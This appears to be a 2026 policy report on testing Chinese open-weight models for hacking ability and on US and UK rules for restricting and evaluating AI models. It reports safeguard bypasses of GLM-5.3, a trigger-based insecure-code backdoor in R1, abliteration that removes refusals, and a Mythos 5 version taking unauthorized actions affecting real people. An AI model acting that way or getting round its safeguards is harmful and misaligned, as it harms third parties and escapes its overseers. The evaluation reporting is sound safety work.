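The institutes also used The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network with about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

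That single success matters more to a network defender than the averages do, since a criminal can keep trying. However, the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route deliberately built in for the attacker. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended business networks if someone gave it initial access.

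The assessment does not express the result in months. Kimi K3's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than the scores of models tested on several benchmarks. Assessing a model within a week of its release gives defenders more notice, but it made this assessment somewhat less reliable.

The patch-based tasks in ExploitBench also resemble real attacks. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

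### The UK institute's estimate of four to seven months

The UK institute published its own study of the lag in July, shortly before Kimi K3's weights were due to be released. The study compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, and covered only hacking.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks. A technically minded beginner could solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight are for experts with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

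The institute also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was released. V4 Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on this test, so the headline range of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2 rather than V4 Pro.

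AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. A model may also stall either because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. The institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so their real lag may be slightly shorter.

In 2025 the institute had found a lag of six to ten months in unpublished tests. The lag later fell to four to seven months, but the difference in ability may not have shrunk, because frontier models were also improving faster. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in November 2025 that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete doubled every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. At the earlier pace, an eight-month lag means that the best closed models can handle tasks twice as long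 as Chinese open-weight models can. At the later pace, a lag of five and a half months means tasks about 2.2 times as long.

On December 8, the institute reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has "broadly held". The lag was about four months if measured to Kimi K3.1 Pro's launch in October, or five if measured to the release of its weights in November.

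### Why the estimates differ

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese open-weight models lag by six to seven months in hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind this estimate. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart caution that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

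In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka got a much smaller lag from general benchmarks. For each open-weight model, he found the first closed model to equal or beat its score on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

| Source and subject | Open-weight model | Closest earlier model | Lag | Counted up to |
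|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, general | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | About 8 months | The evaluation, spring 2026 |
| CAISI, general | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months | Release, June 2026 |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months | Release, June 2026 |
| AISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.5 | 4 to 7 months | Release, June 2026 |
| Mantell and Stewart, hacking | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
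| Raschka, general | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | Release of the weights, November 2026 |
| Raschka, general | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days | December 3, 2026 |

Some of the disagreement comes from using different end dates. The UK institute counts from the release of the older model to the release of the newer one. Epoch AI counted up to the date of its analysis, at least a month after GLM-5.3 came out. A lag counted this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Counting to GLM-5.3's release instead would reduce Epoch AI's estimate to six months or less, which is within the UK institute's range. Raschka reports both dates, which differ by 29 days for the same model with the same score.

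The choice of benchmarks makes a larger difference. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online tracker that also uses an Artificial Analysis index, puts V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind, while the US center put it eight months behind. Since the model and its release date are the same, almost all of the difference must come from the tests and how each side combined them.

The lag also varies with the subject tested, though not always in the same direction. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index in early 2026, shorter than its later figure for hacking. But the US center found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. The hacking estimates are more useful to a government worried about attacks on hospitals, and a general index is more useful to one choosing a model to summarize documents.

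All these estimates compare models that the public can use. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lag behind what American laboratories have built is probably longer.

### Secret questions, prices and national interest

Hartford's 2025 complaint that nobody could check the US center's private benchmarks applies even more strongly to the V4 Pro evaluation, because the eight-month figure depends heavily on two unpublished tests. The center replied that it had committed to its set of benchmarks beforehand and had not picked them for their results. This addresses the suspicion that it chose tests V4 Pro would fail, but it would be more convincing if the center published each list before testing, especially since by July the results no longer included abstract reasoning.

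The center has good reason to keep some questions secret, but studies with public data can give outsiders some reassurance. The Decoder describes one by Lyptus Research, which published all its data and estimated from 291 hacking tasks that open models lag by 5.7 months. That result is close to the governments' estimates for hacking, but it cannot confirm the eight-month lag in general ability.

The same study shows how much limiting computation can affect scores. GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks that take a human 3.1 hours when limited to two million tokens (word fragments), and tasks that take 10.5 hours when limited to ten million. The US center gave models one million weighted tokens per task on PortBench and the hacking challenges. Equal token limits are a reasonable way to compare models, but they favor those that need fewer tokens to solve a problem. A cheap model that uses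 many tokens could do better if every model had the same budget in dollars.

The center's cost comparison has a different weakness, in that it covers only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. The center excluded the others because they did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher.

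The center excluded expensive models in advance, which ruled out the comparisons in which V4 Pro would have saved the most. The excluded models included GPT-5, which the center itself had matched with V4 Pro in ability. The UK institute compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, its closest match on the short hacking tasks, and found that V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. The institute used the developers' advertised prices and counted only tasks that both models solved every time. The American comparison is useful to someone looking for the cheapest adequate model, but a company that already pays for Opus would care more about the British one.

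The center also has a national interest in the outcome, and in 2025 the commerce secretary used its DeepSeek results to warn against foreign models. However, its 2026 findings include some favorable to Chinese models, such as V4 Pro's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. The center also worked with Britain on Kimi K3, but Britain is a close ally and depends on American companies for early access to their models, so its agreement is not fully independent.

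A wider range of evaluators tested GLM-5.3. Japan's institute had originally planned to rely on foreign partners' tests, but on October 30 it published its own assessment. It found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for any openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

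*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time and never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells competing models and has a commercial reason to publicize this result. But GLM-5.3's weights are public, so anyone can check the figures for that model.

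### What a test of downloaded weights can show

When a developer publishes a model's weights, every tester can use the same file. A laboratory in Tokyo can repeat a public benchmark on the same model that the US center tested, and the developer cannot change or withdraw that model in the meantime. Testers can also use private questions without sending them to the developer's servers.

Two copies of a model may still behave differently. The center ran a version of GLM-5.2 that stores each parameter in eight bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to use that version for its own customers. The center reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that the compression had not hurt performance much.

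The comparison of safeguards also depends on the setup. The center left the American companies' external filters on and added none to the Chinese models, as if a company had downloaded and run them without extra protection. This is realistic for many buyers, but a company that adds its own filters could get better results from the Chinese models.

Hidden behavior is much harder to find. If 1,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no harmful behavior, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that such prompts would produce it less than 0.3 percent of the time. But random prompts are very unlikely to reveal a backdoor that responds to one particular phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹⁶ four-word sequences, and testing a million of them would cover one in ten billion. CrowdStrike's researchers thought to try politically sensitive subjects, which is how they found that R1 wrote less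 secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet. The center's report on GLM-5.2 includes no test for backdoors, although looking for them in foreign models is one of the center's official tasks.

Users can also change a model after the tests. Abliteration, for example, edits the weights to remove a model's tendency to refuse. CAISI did not test any model altered this way and describes its safeguards results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. Further training can make a model better at a particular task, such as attacking one kind of software. A criminal group that could afford this could have a more capable model than the one CAISI tested in July, and it would have no reason to publish the weights.

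## 2025 and 2026: restricting foreign models, from government devices to the market

The US center and its counterparts abroad can publish poor results for a Chinese model, but only other parts of government can stop people from using it. In early 2025 several governments barred DeepSeek from officials' devices, and the United States later stopped its agencies from buying it. The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 started a dispute in Washington over whether American companies should be allowed to use Chinese models.

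### Government devices

Governments can restrict what staff install on government devices without passing a new law. On January 31, 2025, eleven days after R1's release, Taiwan's digital ministry told agencies not to use DeepSeek, relying on cybersecurity rules from 2019. On February 4, Australia's Home Affairs Department issued a mandatory direction under the government's protective security rules, ordering agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. South Korea's foreign, trade and defense ministries blocked DeepSeek on work computers the same week.

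Texas was the first American state to restrict DeepSeek. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that New York followed on February 10, citing foreign surveillance and censorship, and Virginia on February 11. Virginia's order also covers contract employees of state agencies.

These governments acted months before the US center published any test of DeepSeek. They were mainly concerned about where the data went, and a device ban is a reasonable response to that concern. It stops an official from pasting a draft budget into a Chinese service on a work computer, but it does not cover the official's private phone and may miss contractor software that contains DeepSeek's weights. There is little public evidence of how many officials used DeepSeek before the bans or kept using it afterwards.

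### Procurement

Congress has previously used its annual defense law to keep Chinese suppliers out of government. The Institute for Law & AI traces the practice to the law for fiscal year 2019, which effectively barred the government from using the telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. Section 1532 of the law for fiscal year 2026 bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI systems from DeepSeek and its backer, the Chinese hedge fund High Flyer, and from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea generally, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The law also bars contractors from using these systems, but the defense secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as scientific research, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

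For civilian agencies, the government used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. An interagency council recommends excluding a supplier or removing its products. The homeland security secretary, the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence then each decide whether to issue an order for the systems they oversee, as *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains* explains. The supplier has 30 days to respond to the recommendation and, if an order is issued, 60 days from notice of it to appeal to a federal court, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The council does not publish its recommendations, so outsiders may never see the full case against a company.

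The homeland security secretary issued such an order against DeepSeek on July 24, 2026. Nagle (2026) reported in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* that the public learned of it only in October. Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, although they can request exceptions. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) quotes a passage extending the order to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

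The order is broader than the published reasons for it. According to *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026), those reasons include that DeepSeek has servers in China and that Chinese authorities could access sensitive American data. The order still applies to the product of a company that runs the weights on a server in Virginia, even though that company sends no data to China.

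That breadth could affect buyers outside government. Suppose a company sells scheduling software built on DeepSeek to one federal agency and 500 private firms. It would have to replace the model for the agency, and maintaining two versions may cost more than replacing it for everyone. The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that experts expect a similar effect on software firms and cloud providers. The article appeared less than a week after the order became public, so this was a forecast.

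Two proposals would go further. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill introduced on October 1, 2026, would stop the whole federal government from buying AI models developed by "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on such models. The Senate's draft defense law for fiscal year 2027 lists ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu (the former name of Z.ai). It also covers "derivative models", which are substantially derived from a restricted model by further training, compression, merging or training on its output, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Neither proposal had become law by December 5.

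### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Standards could also bring test results into government contracts. NIST, the US center's parent agency, can write guidelines for testing models but cannot make companies follow them. Just Security cites SP 800-171, a NIST publication on protecting sensitive but unclassified government information, as an example of how guidance can become compulsory.

NIST published the document in 2015. The Pentagon then put a clause in its contracts that gave suppliers until the end of 2017 to meet the requirements, and made them impose the same requirements on subcontractors who handled the information. In November 2025 the Pentagon began phasing in a certification program that requires some suppliers to get an outside assessment. A supplier that falsely claims to comply can face a fraud case. NIST gained no power over companies, since the obligation comes from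 the contracts they sign.

A standard for AI models could develop the same way. NIST might publish a test of whether an agent resists hijacking and suggest a passing score. Cloud companies could adopt the test because their customers' auditors ask for it, and an agency could later require suppliers to pass it. A supplier whose chosen model failed would have to replace the model or lose the sale. The same test would apply to American models, so the Chinese government would find it harder to call the rule protectionist. But the rule would only affect companies that want government business, and developers could game a known test.

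The US center has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, the federal procurement agency. NIST says it will support evaluation at the purchasing stage for USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to AI models. Buyers could then see test results before they depend on a model, but a bad result would affect purchases only if the procurement agency acted on it. Just Security estimates that a robust testing operation, including regular tests of Chinese models, would cost $60 million a year, about four times the center's reported funding for 2026.

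### Critical infrastructure and cloud companies

Rules for critical infrastructure affect organizations the government may not own, such as power companies and hospitals. Taiwan's January 2025 instruction covered critical infrastructure as well as government agencies. South Korea's state-run nuclear operator blocked DeepSeek on its own initiative. The governor of Texas also spoke of protecting critical infrastructure, but a ban on state devices does not bind a private utility, whose engineers could still use DeepSeek to write control software.

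Cloud companies are a more efficient target because one host may supply a model to thousands of businesses. No general American rule requires them to test a Chinese model before offering it. Just Security found only one major provider, Microsoft, that had publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model. Microsoft made that claim when it announced that it would host R1. It now says in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", which leaves customers to assess the models' risks.

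The Department of Justice's rule *Provisions Pertaining to Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data* (2024) prohibits some transactions that would give China or other countries of concern access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk, and sets security conditions for others. A hospital chain that hired a Chinese company to process 50,000 patients' records with a model in Beijing would have to comply. If the chain ran the same model on its own servers, with no Chinese company involved, the rule would not restrict it. The rule therefore addresses one of the main objections to Chinese models while leaving the models on the market.

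### The US authority over technology supply chains

The Commerce Department's power over information and communications technology and services (ICTS) could support a much broader restriction. Department of Commerce (2024) traces this power to a 2019 executive order, which gave the commerce secretary emergency economic powers that Congress had granted the president. If the department finds an unacceptable risk, it can prohibit transactions involving technology from a company that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. Two earlier decisions show how the department could treat a model developer.

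In June 2024 the department banned antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. New sales had to stop in July and updates in September. The department reasoned that Russian law could compel Kaspersky to help the intelligence services, and that antivirus software has privileged access to customers' computers. The decision did not depend on how well the software worked. People could legally keep using their copies, but antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, and Kaspersky closed its American business.

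The department could apply the same reasoning to Moonshot. It would have to show that Chinese authorities could influence the company in a way that endangers American users, but it would not need a bad test result. It could then stop American firms from hosting Kimi K3 or connecting their products to Moonshot's own service. That service closely resembles Kaspersky's software because it receives customers' data and the company can change it at any time. The resemblance is weaker for downloaded weights, which have no connection to Moonshot and keep working without updates.

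Kimi K3's license would make large hosts easier to regulate. A company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, the Chinese developer of K3, before using the model commercially. The department could prohibit large American cloud companies from making that agreement.

The other decision, the connected-vehicle rule of January 2025, covered a category of products. It prohibits certain communication and self-driving software from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction, starting with model year 2027 vehicles. Restrictions on communication hardware start with model year 2030. Manufacturers and importers must declare that they comply.

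A similar rule for AI could cover, for example, all coding assistants built on models from companies under Chinese jurisdiction. Official tests could help regulators decide which models and uses were risky enough to include. The rule would apply to new developers automatically, whereas a ban on Moonshot alone would let its competitors replace it. But the vehicle rule generally exempts open-source software, and a model rule with the same exemption might miss many of the models that worry officials. The roughly two years that carmakers got to change their software would also be too long for AI, because Chinese developers release new models every few months.

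Either approach could face a court challenge. The emergency powers law exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A company could argue that the exemption also covers published model weights. The government would presumably reply that a model is working software, like Kaspersky's products.

The Commerce Department does not appear to have used its ICTS authority against any AI model or developer as of December 5, 2026. Zhou found no general commercial ban on Chinese open-weight models as of mid-October. The department issued a new rule on November 16, which *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes as a limit on remote access to advanced American chips. The rule makes training harder for Chinese developers but does not restrict Americans who use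 their models.

### Why officials have held back

The government has also considered adding more Chinese developers to the Entity List. A listing mainly restricts what Americans can export to a company, though it may also discourage cautious companies from using its models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) says that a listing would effectively block American access to a developer's technology without a license, but the case of Zhipu suggests otherwise. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025, yet Just Security found that the American coding tools Cursor and Windsurf had integrated its models, and its weights remained available for download.

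Relations with Beijing have delayed even this measure. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding the companies to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction. In February, the government published a list of companies affiliated with the Chinese military, which newly included Alibaba and Baidu, and withdrew it shortly afterwards. *Chinese Company Names Suddenly 'Withdrawn' From Federal US Government List* (2026) notes that officials had reportedly shelved several technology restrictions the day before, ahead of a planned meeting between the two presidents.

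The order against DeepSeek covered only government systems, but China still objected. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures" against actions that caused substantive harm. A ban on commercial use would affect far more customers and probably provoke a stronger reaction.

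### The dispute over Kimi K3

The case for restricting Kimi K3 starts with its weak safeguards and the political bias that official tests found in other Chinese models. Just Security adds that a rule limited to government networks could miss code that a startup may write with a Chinese model today and sell to a defense contractor next year. The article also argues that cheap Chinese models are displacing American open-weight developers. If those developers gave up, American companies would depend more on Chinese models.

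The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also said that Moonshot had used advanced American chips, some of them in Thailand, and had trained Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable 5, a practice called distillation. The Chinese government has dismissed American accusations of distillation by Chinese companies. If Kratsios is right, that is a reason to penalize Moonshot, but it does not show that the model is dangerous to its users.

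Opponents of a ban point out that companies can inspect the weights of Chinese open models, modify them and run them on American computers without sending any data to China. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) cites an Axios report that American companies increasingly use these models because they are cheaper and about as good as American ones. Critics quoted in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) warn that a ban would stifle innovation and encourage monopolies, since customers would have fewer free alternatives to the big American services.

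Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, said that excellent open-source models "should be used". Nvidia has a commercial interest in their use because companies that run their own models need chips. It has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American startup whose first open-weight model, Beam, came out in October 2026. Models like Beam could reduce dependence on China without a ban, if they are good and cheap enough for companies to choose them.

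Local hosting addresses the concern about data, but not those about bias, insecure code or backdoors. The seriousness of these risks depends on how the model is used. Bias about Tiananmen Square, for example, matters far more in a history app than in a program that sorts invoices. A rule based on how companies use a model would fit these risks better than a blanket ban, but would be harder to write and enforce.

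### Whether it is too late once the weights are public

Just Security, which favors strong restrictions, concedes that a ban cannot recall downloaded weights. Restrictions can still have an effect, because most people who use a large model never download it. R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters, which at eight bits each take up about 670 gigabytes, dozens of times the memory of an ordinary laptop. Smaller versions run on cheaper machines but are less capable. Most businesses therefore use a large model through a cloud company or a finished product, and a state can regulate both.

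| Restriction | What it can still achieve after release | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Device ban | Keeps the app and the model off government computers | Officials' own devices |
| Procurement condition | Keeps the model out of products the government buys | Companies with no government customers |
| Infrastructure rule | Lets a supervisor order a hospital or utility to replace the model | Sectors without a supervisor |
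| Hosting rule | Removes the model from domestic cloud services and coding tools | Foreign hosts and companies with their own servers |
| Market ban | Stops open commercial sale and makes new versions harder to get | Copies already in private hands, and anyone willing to break the law |

A hosting rule or market ban would also become more effective over time. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2, so a business limited to an old version would soon fall behind competitors using newer models. This gives law-abiding companies a reason to switch even though their copies still work, but a criminal can keep using the old copy for attacks or get the new one from a foreign website.

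Enforcement is harder when a company changes a model's weights and renames it. The Senate's definition of a derivative model would cover this, but an inspector would still have to prove where the model came from. A signed declaration, like those in the vehicle rule, would help because a company that lied could face penalties without the government having to inspect every product. Models trained on another model's output would remain a problem, since their developers may not know the source of all their training data.

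The objection therefore defeats only some of the reasons for a ban. A ban is a poor way to stop criminals from using Kimi K3 for hacking, because they are the people least likely to obey it. It could work much better at keeping a biased or easily hijacked model out of banks and hospitals.

### Countries that import models from both sides

Almost any government can adopt device bans and procurement rules, but outside the United States, concerns about foreign models may extend to American ones. In February 2025, South Korea's interior ministry urged agencies to be careful about what they entered into ChatGPT as well as DeepSeek. A government that adopted the Kaspersky reasoning would have to consider American suppliers too, because American law can compel companies to hand over data they store abroad. It might still trust Washington more than Beijing, but it could not base that judgment on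 tests of the models.

Both suppliers also attach conditions. The American AI Exports Program promotes packages of chips, models and software to other countries. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) reports that the program excludes Chinese companies and technologies. The company in the package that owns the model, or adapts an open-weight one, must be at least 51 percent American-owned, though the Commerce Department can make exceptions. A country that accepts a package may find it harder to switch to a Chinese model later. Tang reports that the November chip rule also adds licensing requirements for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

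Fudan University, in Shanghai, has published a commentary arguing that countries may come to need White House approval to build their own digital infrastructure. China is moving in a similar direction. Chan reports that in October 2026 Beijing proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models. An importing country could lose access to new models from either the United States or China.

For such a country, it is partly an advantage that nobody can recall downloaded weights. A hospital in Brazil with its own copy of GLM-5.2 could keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government decided, as long as the model's license and the hospital's hardware allowed it. But the hospital would have to find and fix the model's weaknesses, and could not count on the developer for help.

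## September to November 2026: Britain's early access is interrupted and governments share testing

Testing bodies can also lose access to foreign models. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute had tested models before release for more than two years, but always with the developers' consent, so it had no legal way to object.

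*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between Politico's September 24 report of the request and the Telegraph's October 11 report of its withdrawal. The gap was longer for at least one model. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported on September 9 that Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time. If access returned on the day of the Telegraph's report, the institute had waited at least 32 days for Mythos 5.1.

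### The request and its withdrawal

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy. A British official confirmed Politico's story to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, places the request amid wider White House concern about AI's cyber risks.

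This is a sensible reason to delay a public release, since a model that is good at hacking can find flaws in government networks before anyone has fixed them. It is a weaker reason to keep the model from an ally's testers, because Anthropic was already supplying Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organizations and the institute had experience with unreleased models.

A senior American official also told Politico that the companies were American and that reviewing models first was "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's unbroken record of testing Anthropic's models before release. Earlier American reviews may have finished in time for Britain to run its own tests, or the policy may have been newer than the official implied.

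The administration had been intervening in releases for months. In June it asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, shortly after a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI complied, although its chief executive told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers. The September request may therefore have been part of a general attempt to control early access that affected several bodies, including the UK institute.

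Mythos 5.1 is the only model Anthropic is known to have withheld. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) also connects the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but neither company confirmed this. The companies launched all three on September 22, two days before Politico's story, so the institute could presumably test them through an ordinary account. But it would have had to test them with the safeguards on, and would have lost the chance to warn the developers before launch.

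The Telegraph credited the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarizes the newspaper's report that the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The White House and the companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the change, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). None of these accounts mentions a written guarantee, so the White House could presumably make the same request again.

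Anthropic appears to have complied with a request that had no known legal force. Voluntary testing therefore needs the consent of both the developer and its home government. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give international partners access "as quickly as possible", so the episode is poor evidence that the companies had become less willing to work with the institute. There is also no public sign that the delay caused the institute to miss a dangerous flaw, though such a flaw might not have become public.

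### What early access had produced

By April 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 models from leading companies. Narayan gave this figure in an answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and added that the institute suggests improvements to developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the annual report of the institute's former ministry, write that its pre-deployment tests found dozens of vulnerabilities. That total is little help in judging how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many the developers fixed.

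In September 2025 OpenAI said the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said one jailbreak found through government testing had led it to redesign part of its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. Both companies chose what to disclose and had reason to present the partnership as a success. Still, a redesign is stronger evidence of influence than a developer's thanks in a safety document.

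The institute also gets versions of models that customers cannot buy, such as Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards disabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this version took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs of a British hacking test.

Some of the institute's work does not depend on early access. Several other national bodies, including the American one, use Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help set requirements for private testing firms, which Britain's accreditation service could then certify. They also suggest research on verification and ways to trace what AI agents have done. Ministers would have to widen the institute's mandate for some of this work. The work would make the institute less vulnerable to another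 interruption, but testers who only see models after release may find it harder to design tests for the next generation.

### Whether Britain should compel access

The British government once promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models and a statutory footing for the institute, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The statute was meant to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, so even this plan might not have let it demand a model.

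The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making the AI Security Institute an independent technical body but not a regulator, because regulatory powers would threaten its reputation as a trusted adviser. Parliament could respect that concern by giving a separate regulator the power to order developers to admit the institute's testers. South Korea already divides regulation and testing between its science ministry and its safety institute.

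On November 18, 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about safety. The list also includes the lack of mandatory incident reporting, independent checks of companies' safety claims, and a power to halt deployment. These gaps need separate solutions, because with a right of access alone, the institute could discover that a model was dangerous but could not stop the developer from releasing it.

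The government had already proposed a narrower route to some of these powers in October, when it tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) argues that the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models and penalize those that refuse. If an energy company used a foreign model, the developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment more modestly, as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules to follow after consultation.

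Both descriptions may be accurate, since a broad clause can have a narrow stated purpose. Ministers would later decide much of what the clause covers in practice. Even on Smith's reading, the bill would apply to a model only through its use in critical services, which is different from a duty to submit every advanced model for testing before release.

The argument over that duty resumed on December 5, when Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, called for developers to give independent researchers access to models before commercial release, including models with downloadable weights. She compared this to safety checks on aircraft and medicines. She also contrasted worldwide spending on AI, which she put at more than £2 trillion a year, with the UK institute's £80 million. Much of the larger sum presumably pays for data centers and chips.

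The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected legislation to require independent testing. He argued that if Britain acted alone, it could lose access to foreign technology, including technology it needed for defense. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that the government prefers international safeguards, which it hopes to negotiate as the Manchester Compact during its 2027 G20 presidency.

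Some evidence suggests that regulation delays releases. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU. But Britain had no general AI law, so other causes must explain its 7 percent. If the EU's AI rules caused the entire difference between the two figures, they would account for 4 percent of releases. A strict testing law could have a larger effect, particularly if a developer thought the British market was too small to justify the work.

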